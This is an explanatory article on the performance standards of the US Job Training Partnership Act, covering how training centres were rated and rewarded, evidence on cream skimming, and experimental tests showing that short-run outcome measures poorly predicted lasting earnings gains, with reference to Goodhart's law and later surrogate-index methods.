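# Performance standards in the US Job Training Partnership Act: cream skimming, short-run measures and Goodhart's law

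## How the programme rated and rewarded its training centres

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) was a 1982 United States law that created a federal job training programme for disadvantaged people. The programme, also commonly called the JTPA, was the largest of its kind until a successor replaced it in July 2000. Economists remember it mainly for how it paid the local bodies that ran it. Each year the authorities rated more than 600 training centres on how many of their trainees had jobs, and at what wages, and gave extra money to the centres that did well. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) used a randomized experiment to test whether those ratings tracked the lasting gains that training produced, and found almost no relation. Training programmes in Canada and Germany have used similar ratings, so the question also matters outside the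 United States.

### Clients, services and the aim of the law

Most participants were poor. At least nine in ten had to come from households that received cash welfare or food stamps or had a low income over the previous six months, or else qualify under a few narrower tests. The rest could have some other barrier to work, such as poor English or a criminal record. Centres offered occupational classroom training, subsidised on-the-job training at private firms, and help with looking for work. Young people could also get basic education and work experience. Centres usually bought these services from community colleges, non-profit groups and private firms. A local board with a business majority decided whom to serve and which services to buy. According to *Job Training Partnership Act* (1996), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), about a million people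 took part each year, and in the late 1980s a typical participant received three to four months of training at a cost of roughly $2,400.

Even so, the money reached fewer than 3 percent of those eligible, as Courty, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) note in *U.S. Employment and Training Programs and Performance Standards System Design*. Centres therefore had to choose whom to serve, and the U.S. Congress, in the *Job Training Partnership Act* (1982), directed them towards people who "can benefit from, and who are most in need of," such opportunities. These two aims may conflict. A person with little schooling and no recent job may need help most yet gain less from a few months' course than somebody closer to employment. It is also possible that the neediest gain most. The Act's wording does not settle this, and Heckman and colleagues treat it as an empirical question.

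### From measure to reward

Centres were rated yearly. The federal Department of Labor defined the performance measures on which it wanted them rated. Most of these depended on termination, the formal recording that a trainee had left the programme. In 1987 every required measure described the trainee's situation on the termination date. In 1988 the department added measures taken 13 weeks after termination, and it later dropped those taken on the termination date.

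| Performance measure | How to calculate a centre's score |
|---|---|
| Employment at termination | Share of the year's leavers who had a job on the termination date |
| Hourly wage at termination | Average wage on that date, counting only leavers with a job |
| Employment at follow-up | Share of leavers who had a job 13 weeks after termination |
| Weekly earnings at follow-up | Average weekly earnings 13 weeks after termination, counting only leavers with a job |

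The programme also used separate employment rates for welfare recipients, a set of measures for young people and, in the early years, the cost per trainee placed in a job. Courty and Marschke (2011) point out in *The JTPA Incentive System* that the employment and wage scores were averages, so a centre earned nothing extra for training more people. It could score higher with a small group of promising trainees than with a large mixed one, even if that left part of its budget unspent. A client who arrived with a job and still held it on leaving also counted as a success.

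The performance standard was the level a centre had to reach on each measure. For most measures, the department started from the 25th percentile of centres' results in the preceding two years, which three quarters of them had exceeded. For wages, it started from the median. These starting points rose as results improved. Courty, Heinrich and Marschke (2011), in *Setting the Standards*, report that the starting point for adult employment at termination was 47.0 percent in 1984 and 68.0 percent in 1988–89, although the first figure was based largely on results from before the incentives took hold.

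A centre in a depressed town could hardly match one in a booming suburb, so the department offered a formula for adjusting the target:

target = D + β₁(x₁ − x̄₁) + β₂(x₂ − x̄₂) + …

Here D is the national starting point, each x is a characteristic of the centre's clients or its local economy, and x̄ is the national average of that characteristic. The weights β came from a regression of centres' past results on the same characteristics. Courty and Marschke give the 1987 weights for adult employment at termination. The weight on local unemployment was −0.623, so if local unemployment was 8.8 percent, against a national average of 8.0, the centre's target fell by half a percentage point. The weight on the share of welfare recipients was −0.276. If 35.0 percent of a centre's clients received welfare, against 29.8 percent nationally, its target fell by another 1.4 points.

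The second of these corrections was meant to discourage cream skimming, which is choosing clients because they will score well on the short-run measures rather than because they will gain most from the programme. The formula could only adjust for traits that the department recorded, so a caseworker who could tell a determined welfare recipient from a discouraged one could still pick the one likely to score better. The formula also ignored the kind of training a centre provided, so a centre that offered long courses instead of quick help with job search got no allowance for doing so.

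States paid centres according to their results, but the rules varied widely. States could modify the federal standards and add other measures; in 1988, nine of the 16 states that Courty and Marschke studied paid centres for enrolling groups such as high school dropouts. Indiana paid a centre only if it met every standard. Minnesota in 1987 required five out of seven, and Iowa paid separately for each standard met. Georgia gave the full award for meeting the standards and nothing more for exceeding them, while Illinois kept raising the award until a centre was 40 percent above the standard. In New Jersey, centres competed for rank. According to Heckman and colleagues, raising trainees' average employment or wages never reduced a centre's award under any of the state rules.

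Congress set aside 6 percent of each state's allotment for these awards and for technical help to centres that fell short. Heckman and colleagues put the reward for a successful centre at as much as 20 to 30 percent of its regular budget. But in Courty and Marschke's national data for 1987, the average award was 7 percent of a centre's budget, though one centre received 57 percent. If a centre missed its standards two years running, the governor had to impose a reorganisation and could hand the programme to another operator.

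Awards went to the centre, not to its staff. The rules allowed a centre to spend up to 30 percent of an award on staff pay, but only three of 30 administrators in one survey said they did so. Courty and Marschke suggest other reasons for managers to care about awards. A larger budget meant more training for clients, a good score helped a manager's reputation, and mayors liked to cite awards as proof of success against local poverty. Caseworkers may have felt the incentive more weakly, since each could leave the effort to colleagues and still share in the result.

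### Outcome and impact

All four measures in the table record outcomes, meaning a person's earnings or employment after training, whatever the cause. The programme's impact is the difference between that outcome and the counterfactual, which is the outcome the same person would have had without the programme. For example, a trainee who earns $10,000 in the year after training but would have earned $9,500 anyway raises her centre's score, though the programme increased her earnings by only $500. Another trainee who earns $6,000 but would otherwise have earned $3,000 lowers the average, although his gain is six times hers.

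Heckman and colleagues write the outcome with training as Y¹, the outcome without it as Y⁰, and the impact as Δ = Y¹ − Y⁰. A training programme is an investment, so its value for one person depends on the impacts over the whole of later life:

value = Σ Δₐ / (1 + r)ᵃ − c

The sum runs over the years a after training, r is the discount rate on later gains, and c is the cost of the training. In simplified form, the programme rewarded a centre when its trainees' average Y¹ in the first period after training reached a threshold. The calculation did not include Y⁰ or any later year.

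Congress had asked for something closer to impact, defining the basic measure of performance for adults as the increase in employment and earnings "resulting from participation in the program." Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, explain that the Department of Labor wrongly believed that practically all participants were out of work when they entered, so that any job afterwards would be a gain. But comparing earnings before and after the programme would not have measured its impact either. People tend to enter training programmes after a drop in their earnings, a pattern known as Ashenfelter's dip after the economist who described it in 1978, and some of them would have recovered without help.

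The programme settled on outcomes for practical reasons. Nobody can observe what a trainee would have earned without the training, so an estimate of impact needs a comparison group, and it takes years to follow that group and analyse the data. Managers have to decide whom to enrol long before the results are ready. Estimates of impact are also expensive because they require skilled analysts repeatedly, whereas a clerk can work out an employment rate from the centre's own records. Even an incentive system that works may not be worth the money if it costs too much. Economists also dispute the statistical methods for estimating impact without an experiment, and an experiment means turning eligible people away by lot, which is politically awkward.

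Doing without performance rewards also had drawbacks. Barnow and Smith describe the federal government's problem as getting states, local governments and contractors with their own aims to pursue federal ones. A fixed payment would have let them follow their own priorities, and reimbursing whatever they spent would have encouraged waste. Rewarding short-run outcomes at least tied money to something that resembled the federal goal.

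It was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. The standard warning about proxies comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, who wrote in 1975 about British attempts to manage the economy through the money supply. Past data had shown a fairly steady relation between money, interest rates and incomes, but it broke down when policymakers began to rely on it. Goodhart concluded that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." This is Goodhart's law, which many people know in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both versions apply to a measure that was good to begin with. In the JTPA case that is in doubt, since trainees' wages at termination might have had little to do with their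 long-run gains even if no centre had ever been rewarded for them.

### The National JTPA Study

The National JTPA Study, a large experiment commissioned by the Department of Labor in 1986, provides estimates of the programme's impact that do not depend on the ratings. It covered more than 20,000 people who applied at 16 training centres between November 1987 and September 1989. After a centre accepted an applicant, a random draw assigned that person to a treatment group, which could enter the programme, or a control group, which the centre had to turn away for 18 months. Interviewers asked about jobs and earnings around 18 months after the draw, and again at around 30 months for a smaller sample. Since chance alone separated the two groups, the control group's average earnings show what the treatment group would have earned without access to the programme.

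GAO notes that the 16 centres in the experiment were not chosen at random and may not represent the country. Applicants were randomly assigned only after a centre had accepted them, so the experiment compares only people whom a centre had already agreed to serve. In the adult treatment group, 41 percent of the men and 37 percent of the women dropped out without taking part, while many people in the control group found some training elsewhere. A simple comparison of the two groups therefore understates the programme's effect on those who trained.

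On average the effects were modest. Adult women in the treatment group earned significantly more than their controls at both 18 and 30 months, but adult men, young men and young women did not. GAO later matched the participants to Social Security earnings records and followed them for five years. The women in the treatment group were ahead by roughly $300 to $600 a year for the first four years. The men were ahead by $300 to $500 a year, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first three years. By the fifth year no group differed significantly from its controls. The Department of Labor objected that GAO was making too much of significance tests on single years. The objection has some force, because in the fifth year the women assigned to training still earned about $6,600 on average, against $6,200 for the controls.

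## Whether centres chose the easiest clients, and what it cost

Critics of the JTPA's ratings complained most often about cream skimming. They claimed that centres picked clients who would score well and that the programme achieved less as a result. These two claims need separate evidence, because centres might have picked such clients without lowering the programme's total impact.

### Why a centre might choose clients for their scores

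Heckman and colleagues built a model of a centre with a fixed yearly budget B. The centre decides whom to train, how many people to train and how much to spend on each. It cares about the total impact on its trainees' lifetime earnings, about the number of people it serves, and about who they are. This last concern covers motives unrelated to impact, such as pressure from local politicians to serve certain groups, or the staff's sympathy for the worst-off applicants. The rating system then adds a reward R:

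next year's budget = B + R if this year's trainees reach an average short-run outcome of at least τ, and B otherwise

Such a reward could do good. If a centre's staff take things easy, or if it serves whomever the mayor prefers, the prospect of extra money might push it towards larger impacts, provided that the score tracks impact. Where the score does not track impact, the reward can distort the choices of even a centre that cares about nothing else. In simplified form, such a centre should give up some impact this year whenever

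impact lost this year < (rise in the chance of winning R) × (extra impact that R would buy next year) / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the rate at which the centre discounts the future. Suppose that choosing high scorers lowers this year's total impact by $50,000 but raises the chance of an award from 40 to 90 percent. If the award would buy $150,000 of extra impact next year and ρ is 5 percent, the expected gain is about $71,000, and the centre does better by its own trainees if it plays for the award.

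A centre that gives up impact in trying to reach the threshold, but misses it, gets no extra money in return. Heckman and colleagues point out that the rewards can still lower the total impact of all centres if only a few win them and those few achieve little more with the extra money.

### When cream skimming does harm

In this model, cream skimming means choosing people who will have high earnings just after training (Y¹). Other writers use the term for choosing people who would have high earnings without the programme (Y⁰). In practice these are mostly the same people, because most of the variation in trainees' earnings comes from differences that would have existed anyway.

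Whether cream skimming does harm depends on who gains most from training. If training raises everybody's earnings by $500 at the same cost, a centre has the same total impact whoever it picks. Cream skimming makes the programme more efficient if people with good prospects gain more than others, and wastes money only if they gain less.

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, give an example of a harmful case. A centre offers one classroom course and has room for half its applicants. Some applicants get on with the instructor and learn a lot, while others do not. After the course, some take the first job they find, and others search longer for a better one. These differences produce four groups of equal size:

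| Applicants | Impact | Short-run score |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a lot, take the first job | 100 | 50 |
| Learn a lot, search longer | 120 | 20 |
| Learn little, take the first job | 50 | 50 |
| Learn little, search longer | 80 | 10 |

Trainees gain 110 on average if a centre aims for impact and serves everybody who learns a lot, but 75 if it aims for a high score and serves everybody who takes the first job. This loss of 35 is so large only because the caseworkers in the example can tell who will learn. If they could not, and chose at random, the average gain would be 87.5, and choosing for the score would reduce it by 12.5.

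### Evidence on who got in

To become a trainee, a person had to be eligible, hear of the programme, apply, be accepted and formally enrol. Staff had the most influence over acceptance and enrolment. Comparing trainees with everyone who was eligible therefore mixes the staff's choices with people's own, which can bias the result in either direction. Many eligible people held steady low-wage jobs and had little reason to apply. Their absence makes the trainees look worse off than the eligible population, which could hide cream skimming. People with very little schooling often did not know the programme existed, and their absence looks like cream skimming even if caseworkers turned nobody away.

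Kathryn Anderson, Richard Burkhauser and Jennie Raymond made a comparison of this kind in 1993, combining records of people who enrolled in Tennessee in 1987 with data on eligible people from a national household survey. Heckman and colleagues report that the trainees' job placement rate was 70.7 percent, and that the three economists estimated it would have been 61.6 percent if eligible people had taken part at random. Once they allowed for other traits, high school dropouts were less likely than others to enrol, but black people and welfare recipients were not. The nine-point gap could have arisen because centres practised cream skimming or because some dropouts never applied.

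Heckman and Smith (2011), in *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?*, separated the stages of participation. They used data from four of the 16 centres in the National JTPA Study, where interviewers had also surveyed eligible people who did not take part. Only 35 percent of the men and 42 percent of the women in that survey had heard of the programme by its local name, and 13 percent of the men and 19 percent of the women also knew that they qualified. Eligible women with fewer than ten years of schooling were 18 percentage points less likely to have heard of the programme than otherwise similar high school graduates. Centres did little marketing, so the performance ratings can hardly explain such gaps.

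Other differences arose where staff had more influence. Black people were more likely than white people to be eligible for the programme and to know of it. But among adults and young men, Black people who knew of it were less likely to be accepted, and those accepted were less likely to enrol.

Enrolment gives the best evidence of cream skimming, because only enrolled clients counted towards a centre's score. Centres could delay enrolling applicants they had accepted, and some did not enrol clients who were getting help with job search until those clients had found jobs. Heckman and Smith found that accepted women on food stamps were about 5 percentage points less likely to enrol than other accepted women, which fits cream skimming. Women with family incomes above $15,000 were 13 to 14 points more likely to enrol than those with less than $3,000. That gap may also have arisen because the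 programme normally paid trainees no stipend, so people with other family income could better afford weeks of training.

Heckman and Smith rely most on differences between centres. Enrolment rates were lower in Fort Wayne and Jersey City than in Corpus Christi. They attribute this to heavier use of on-the-job training in the first two centres, since a centre could easily delay enrolment until it had found a willing employer. Their own figures do not fit this explanation well, because staff recommended on-the-job training for 52 percent of applicants in Corpus Christi but only 36 percent in Jersey City. They call the enrolment evidence "suggestive, but not definitive." The 2002 paper was less cautious, describing an earlier version of their analysis as substantial evidence of cream skimming for some groups.

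Another way to isolate the staff's choices is to compare states with different award rules. These rules affected centres but may not have affected applicants, since few people would have known them when deciding whether to apply. Cragg (1995), in *Performance Incentives in Government Subcontracting*, compared states with stronger and weaker incentives between 1983 and 1987, using a national survey that followed young people's work histories. He measured the strength of incentives mainly by the number of standards a centre had to meet to earn an award.

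In states with low unemployment and no special appeals for centres that narrowly failed, people with little work experience were 2.8 times as likely as experienced workers to enter the programme under weak incentives, and 2.3 times as likely under strong ones. In states that allowed appeals, the ratio rose from 2.9 to 3.3 as incentives strengthened. Cragg suggests that appeals protected centres that took on harder cases. But he also found that the states with appeals had a similar pattern of enrolment under the previous federal programme, which had no performance rewards, so the appeals may not be the cause. Two other measures of incentive strength, the share of the state's budget set aside for awards and the number of standards a centre could fail before being punished, explained little.

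The most direct evidence on caseworkers comes from a single centre, in Corpus Christi, Texas. James Heckman, Jeffrey Smith and Christopher Taber (1996) used data from the experiment to predict how much each applicant would earn in the 18 months after acceptance, and how much training would add to that person's lifetime earnings. They found that caseworkers deciding whom to accept favoured applicants with lower predicted earnings, the opposite of cream skimming. They found only weak evidence that caseworkers favoured those with more to gain from training. They concluded that the caseworkers were following their own wish to help the most disadvantaged.

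Staff elsewhere may have felt more pressure. Carolyn Heinrich found that the centre in Cook County, Illinois, wrote performance targets into its contracts with training providers and set them well above the state's standards for the centre itself. Caseworkers there knew the targets well and worked hard to place clients in jobs at low cost.

### What the choice of clients cost

To measure how cream skimming affected the programme's benefits, one has to know whether people with good prospects gain more from training than people with poor ones. The experiment cannot show this directly because it estimates average impacts for groups, not the impact on each person. Heckman and colleagues tried two ways around this problem.

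One approach was to assume that training preserves ranks, so that a woman at the 60th percentile of earnings in the treatment group would also have been at the 60th percentile of the control group if she had been turned away. The impact at each percentile is then the difference between the two groups' earnings. For women, the impact over 18 months was zero up to the 20th percentile, because women in that range earned nothing in either group. It was roughly constant at about $800 from the 20th to the 90th percentile, and rose above that. Choosing a woman at the 80th percentile over one at the 40th therefore made little difference to a centre's impact. Concentrating on the bottom fifth would have made the impact much smaller, at least over those 18 months. The men's estimates were also fairly flat from the 10th to the 50th percentile, then dipped and rose again, with wide margins of error.

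The assumption is strong. Training might help some people a great deal and set others back, so that they swap ranks. The percentile differences would not show this, and the experiment offers no way to observe it.

The other approach avoids this assumption by comparing average impacts, which the experiment does supply, across groups of applicants defined by their situation when they applied. Heckman and colleagues divided each sex by employment status, schooling, welfare receipt and time since the last job, and measured impacts on earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months, making 16 comparisons for each sex. Impacts differed significantly between groups in four of the comparisons for women and one of those for men. Chance alone would be expected to produce one or two significant differences in all 32 comparisons.

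The differences that can be interpreted point in opposite directions. Women on welfare gained an estimated $3,600 over 30 months, while other women lost about $900. Since welfare recipients tended to have poorer short-run outcomes, a centre that avoided them to protect its score would have passed over the women who gained more. Among men, those who already had a job when they applied gained about $2,800 over 18 months, compared with $700 for the unemployed and a loss of $2,200 for those not looking for work. A centre that chose likely high scorers would therefore have chosen the men who gained more, though by 30 months the difference was no longer statistically significant. The two significant differences by time since the last job, both among women, form no clear pattern.

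Cragg offers some evidence of a larger cost. In his simulations, inexperienced trainees' yearly earnings rose by about $2,100 more from before to after the programme than experienced trainees' did. But the earnings of young people with little work experience may have had more room to rise, with or without training. He also found larger rises in states with stronger incentives, which might mean that centres there trained people better, but this difference was not statistically significant.

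Heckman and colleagues concluded in 2002 that cream skimming brought only modest gains or losses in efficiency. They repeated this in 2011, while stressing how noisy the evidence was. One reason to believe them is that caseworkers probably could not have picked the people with most to gain even if they had tried. Caseworkers heard little about how former trainees fared in the long run, and two studies of other programmes found that caseworkers could not predict impacts. If their choices without the performance standards would have been closer to random than well informed, cream skimming would have reduced efficiency less.

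The experiment could also miss losses from the centres' choice of clients, because it included only applicants they had accepted. At Corpus Christi, that was only about a third of applicants. In the four-group example, every trainee at the centre that chooses for the score has a score of 50, although half gain 100 and half gain 50. An economist who studied only those trainees would find no relation between score and impact, and would miss the loss caused by choosing them.

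### Fairness and payments for harder cases

If cream skimming reduced efficiency only slightly, the main objection to it is that it was unfair. Congress had asked centres to serve people most in need, and giving a place to someone with good prospects meant denying it to someone with worse ones. The case for serving needier people is also stronger if the loss was small, because centres could have done so without giving up much impact. But in the percentile estimates, the women with the very lowest earnings showed no gain over 18 months, so a place in the programme may not have been what they needed.

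Heckman and colleagues reply that even the "cream" were poor, because the eligibility rules excluded almost everyone else. Dozens of other training programmes existed, and some may have better suited the people who were hardest to help. This makes the unfairness less serious than if money for the poor had gone to the middle class, but some unfairness remains because most eligible people still got no place.

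Some states tried to influence which clients centres chose by paying them to enrol particular groups. Courty, Kim and Marschke (2011), in *Curbing cream-skimming*, found that when such incentives made a group more valuable to a centre, caseworkers enrolled more of its members. The additional clients performed less well than those enrolled before, as one would expect if centres had already taken the group's strongest candidates. They conclude that these incentives reduce cream skimming between groups but leave room for it within them. A centre that earns more for enrolling high school dropouts can still start with the dropouts who are most likely to find work.

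## Whether short-run results predicted long-run gains

Besides studying how clients were chosen, Heckman and colleagues tested each performance measure by comparing it with the impacts from the National JTPA Study.

### How the test worked

The experiment gives impacts only for groups, so each trainee's impact can't be compared with her score. Heckman and colleagues instead sorted the adults of each sex into 43 groups by race, age, schooling, marital status, time since the last job, welfare, food stamps and training centre. The groups overlap because a person with complete records belongs to eight of them, one for each characteristic.

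For each group, they subtracted the controls' average earnings from the treatment group's. Because many people in the treatment group never enrolled, they divided the difference by the share who enrolled. If women in the treatment group earned an average of $500 more than their controls and 63 percent of the treatment group enrolled, the gain per enrolled woman is $500 / 0.63, or about $794. The correction assumes that an offer of training did not affect the earnings of women who turned it down.

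They also needed a score for each group. Programme staff usually phoned former trainees to ask about their jobs, but Heckman and colleagues did not have those answers. They rebuilt the four measures from termination dates and the job histories in the experiment's surveys, counting any job held within 30 days of the relevant date. Finally, they fitted a line through the 43 groups:

estimated impact of group = a + b × average score of group + error

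The regression gave more weight to groups with more precise impact estimates. A positive b means that groups with higher scores also tended to gain more. Heckman and colleagues looked at impacts on earnings and on the share of months in work, each over 18 and 30 months. They ran a separate regression for each of these four impacts on each of the four measures, making 16 regressions for each sex.

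### What the regressions found

Each entry in the table is the difference in a group's earnings gain associated with a higher score. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a result at least that far from zero if score and gain were unrelated.

| Higher score | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage at termination, $1 more | −$578 (0.06) | −$1,730 (0.18) | +$465 (0.25) | −$1,406 (0.40) |
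| Weekly earnings at follow-up, $40 more | −$150 (0.67) | −$482 (0.74) | +$270 (0.37) | −$830 (0.52) |
| Employment at termination, 10 points more | −$12 (0.90) | −$207 (0.60) | +$254 (0.07) | +$367 (0.53) |
| Employment at follow-up, 10 points more | +$151 (0.31) | −$187 (0.77) | +$258 (0.31) | +$1,872 (0.06) |

Women in groups with a $1 higher wage at termination gained $578 less over 18 months, a large difference given that the average woman who enrolled gained roughly $800. The result most favorable to the ratings is for men's employment at follow-up. The regression coefficient is $18,716 for a rise in the employment rate from zero to 100%, so men in groups with a rate 10 percentage points higher gained about $1,870 more over 30 months.

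The results for months in work are no more encouraging. A $1 higher wage at termination was associated with a 1.8 percentage point smaller gain in women's employment over 18 months. This is the only one of the 32 coefficients that is significant at the 5 percent level, and one or two would be expected by chance alone. Its regression also has the highest R-squared, 0.12, meaning that the score accounts for 12 percent of the variation in estimated impacts between groups.

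Twenty of the 32 coefficients are negative, 15 of them for women. Seven are significant at the 10 percent level, against about three expected by chance. Four of these seven are negative, and the three positive ones all concern men's employment. The tests are not independent, because the same people appear in every regression for their sex and in up to eight groups within each regression. Heckman and colleagues call the relation perverse in many cases, but most of the p-values for those cases are too high to support that claim. The data show no dependable relation and provide only weak evidence of a perverse one among women.

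The low R-squared values are less telling than they look. An estimated impact is the true impact plus sampling error, and no score can predict the error. Suppose that the true 30-month gains of the groups varied with a standard deviation of $1,000, and that the typical standard error was $2,500, which is about what the women's estimates have. Even a score that predicted the true gains perfectly would then reach an R-squared of only

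1,000² / (1,000² + 2,500²) ≈ 0.14

The noise also makes the coefficients imprecise. For every 10 points of women's employment at termination, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 30-month gain about $980 smaller to one about $560 larger. Data like these could fail to reveal a moderately useful measure. Errors in the rebuilt scores would make detection even harder, since random error in a score usually pulls its coefficient towards zero.

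Heckman and colleagues report that the follow-up measures usually predicted impacts less well than those taken at termination. Their figures support this for pay, where the follow-up measures had a lower R-squared in six of eight comparisons, but not for employment, where R-squared was lower in four and higher in four.

They also considered whether the time spent in training could explain the results. People work less while they are on a course, which lowers their earnings over the first 18 months. If this were hiding a good relation between scores and impacts, the scores should have predicted 30-month impacts better than 18-month ones, but they mostly did worse. However, the 30-month sample was less than a quarter the size of the 18-month sample, and the extra noise alone would lower R-squared.

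### Why a good start may say little about later gains

Short-run outcomes predict impacts poorly partly because trainees' outcomes differ mainly in what they would have earned anyway (Y⁰), not in the program's impact on their earnings (Δ). Suppose Y⁰ has a standard deviation of $5,000 across trainees, Δ has a standard deviation of $500, and the two are uncorrelated. Outcomes then account for only 1 percent of the variation in impacts, even when both cover the same period. If the standard deviation of Y⁰ were only $1,000, the share would be 20 percent.

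Heckman and colleagues point out that one benefit of training is that it encourages further training. A woman who finishes a JTPA course and then spends a year at a community college might earn $4,000 less that year than she would have without the programme, but $1,500 more in each of the next ten years, a net gain of $11,000 before discounting. Another woman who takes a job at once might earn $1,000 more in the first year and nothing extra after that. The first woman gains more, but she lowers her centre's employment score while the second raises it. If many trainees behaved like the first woman, high scores would go with small lifetime gains. The regressions do not test this explanation, and 30 months may be too short for the benefits of further schooling to appear.

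### Evidence from other programmes

In their 2011 chapter, Heckman and colleagues compare their results with those of six other studies, four of which reached similar conclusions. Robert Gay and Michael Borus studied people who entered four training programmes between 1968 and 1970. They found that no short-run measure was consistently related to gains in 1973 Social Security earnings, although changes in wages and weeks worked from before to after the programme predicted those gains much better than employment afterwards did. Burt Barnow used data from the JTPA experiment itself and found that earnings and hours in the tenth month after random assignment were at best weakly related to the programme's gains. Michael Cragg's before-and-after comparison of young JTPA trainees is also one of the four.

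The fourth study concerns Job Corps, the largest federal training programme for disadvantaged young people, which also rated its centres. John Burghardt and Peter Schochet divided the centres into high, middle and low performers and found no systematic relation between a centre's rank and its experimental impacts over four years. *Do Job Corps Performance Measures Track Program Impacts?* (Schochet and Burghardt, 2008) again found none with nine years of data.

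Students at the highly rated centres had better outcomes, but so did the members of the control group who would have gone to those centres, according to a research summary from the U.S. Department of Labor (2011). The highly rated centres apparently had students with better prospects, or were in places with better jobs. Schochet (2014), in *When Do Regression-Adjusted Performance Measures Track Longer-Term Program Impacts?*, found that adjusting for such differences, as the JTPA's formula does, changed the centres' scores but left them uncorrelated with impacts. This evidence bears more directly on the reward system than the JTPA regressions do, because it compares centres, which received the rewards, whereas most of the 43 JTPA groups are kinds of people.

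The two remaining studies were more favourable. Daniel Friedlander examined compulsory welfare-to-work programmes in five places. In most of them, groups with higher employment soon after random assignment had larger earnings gains, but not larger savings in welfare payments.

Jeffrey Zornitsky and colleagues found the most favourable evidence for short-run measures, in a programme that trained welfare recipients in seven states as home health aides. Every measure they tried was related to earnings gains in the right direction, and the relationships for the employment and earnings measures were statistically significant or close to it. Measures taken three months after trainees left the programme predicted gains better than those taken when they left, but measures taken at six months were little better than those at three.

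Heckman and colleagues suggest that this programme differed from the JTPA because its clients were alike and all received the same training. Outcomes follow impacts more closely when trainees have similar prospects, as the arithmetic above shows. The programme also prepared people for one occupation in high demand, so probably few went on to further schooling. A short-run measure may therefore work for a narrow programme but fail for one as varied as the JTPA.

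### What the experiment could not detect

The organisers of the National JTPA Study tried to choose large centres at random, but so many refused that they had to use volunteers. The 16 centres resembled others in the country on average, and Heckman and colleagues regard their results as suggestive for the programme as a whole. The results are also restricted to accepted applicants, a limitation the four-group example illustrated.

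The regressions would also miss the benefit of extra staff effort if it helped every trainee equally. If the rewards made staff work harder and so raised every trainee's gain by $100, the constant a would rise but the slope b would not change. A system could therefore improve the whole programme even if its scores didn't predict who gained most. The only evidence Heckman and colleagues found on this effect in a training or employment programme comes from Britain, where rewards raised productivity in small teams but not in large ones.

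The rewards may also have changed which services people received. Heckman and colleagues illustrate this with a centre that serves two groups and offers two services:

| Group and service | Impact | Short-run score |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, classroom training | 100 | 20 |
| Group A, help with job search | 40 | 40 |
| Group B, classroom training | 30 | 10 |
| Group B, help with job search | 40 | 40 |

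A centre that aims for impact gives group A classroom training and group B help with job search. If the groups are the same size, the average impact is 70. An economist with this centre's data would see that the group with the lower score gained more, and could warn that the score was misleading.

Suppose the centre is now rewarded for its score. It gives everybody help with job search, and the average impact falls to 40. Both groups have an impact of 40 and a score of 40, so the data contain no sign of the loss or of the misleading score. The JTPA experiment took place while the rewards were in force, so its flat results are compatible with the rewards having done serious harm of this kind, although the regressions provide no evidence that they did.

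### Better measures

Heckman and colleagues call for long-term studies to find which short-run measures are strongly related to lasting gains before anyone ties money to them. They do not conclude that performance standards can never work.

A later method combines several short-run outcomes into one prediction. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, begin with people whose long-run outcomes are already known, and estimate how well early jobs, earnings and welfare receipt predict those outcomes. They then apply the resulting weights to a new experiment in which only the early outcomes are available. In the simplest version,

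predicted long-run effect = w₁ × (effect on early outcome 1) + w₂ × (effect on early outcome 2) + …

Each w is the weight on one early outcome. The formula uses the programme's effect on these outcomes, measured against a control group, whereas the JTPA's ratings used the outcomes themselves.

The method requires a fair comparison between treatment and control groups. It also assumes that the programme affects the long-run outcome only through the early outcomes in the index, and that these early outcomes predict the long-run outcome equally well in both sets of data.

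Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. They set aside the long-run results of the experiment in Riverside and tried to predict them with weights from three other places. Over nine years, the programme had raised employment in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points and quarterly earnings by $249. With six quarters of early data, the index predicted 6.1 points and $239. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points and $327, which were too high because the early gains faded.

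With two quarters of data, the index predicted only 3.3 points. The JTPA took its follow-up measure at roughly that stage, 13 weeks after a course of three or four months, so even a well-built index might have needed about another year of data.

The close match at six quarters may be partly luck. People in Riverside had long-run employment about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early record and background, and a statistical test rejected the assumption that the places were comparable. One reason might be that Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the other places put more weight on training. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have predicted long-run effects in many programmes, with this one as a first entry.

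*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) warns that programmes commonly affect the final outcome in ways that early measures don't capture. If training led people into college, for example, an index of early jobs and wages would miss much of the training's value.

Online companies face a similar problem when they use short experiments to predict whether a change to a website will keep users for months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 specialists, who largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects seldom have opposite signs. The early effect on the outcome of interest was often hard to improve on as a predictor of the long-run effect, though the specialists still saw no substitute for a long experiment. Websites and job training are very different, but this suggests that the JTPA's greater mistake may have been ignoring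 what trainees would have earned anyway, rather than measuring too soon.

Athey and colleagues designed their index to evaluate programmes, not to reward the people who run them. The machine-learning researchers Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023) study rewards in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*. They model a regulator that pays a hospital according to some measure, and a hospital that chooses its patients to maximise the payment. They compare three measures, which the two trainees from earlier can illustrate. One earns $10,000 but gains only $500, and the other earns $6,000 but gains $3,000.

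| What the centre earns money for | Whom it trains | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | The first trainee only | $500 |
| Average gain | The second trainee only | $3,000 |
| Total gain | Both | $3,500 |

Paying a hospital for its patients' average outcome can even lead it to treat people whom the treatment harms, as long as they do well enough afterwards. Paying for the average gain avoids this, but leads the hospital to treat only those with the most to gain. Only paying for the total gain leads it to treat everyone who would benefit. If the regulator also wants to rank hospitals, it has to adjust the totals for the number and kind of patients each one sees, or large hospitals will rank highest.

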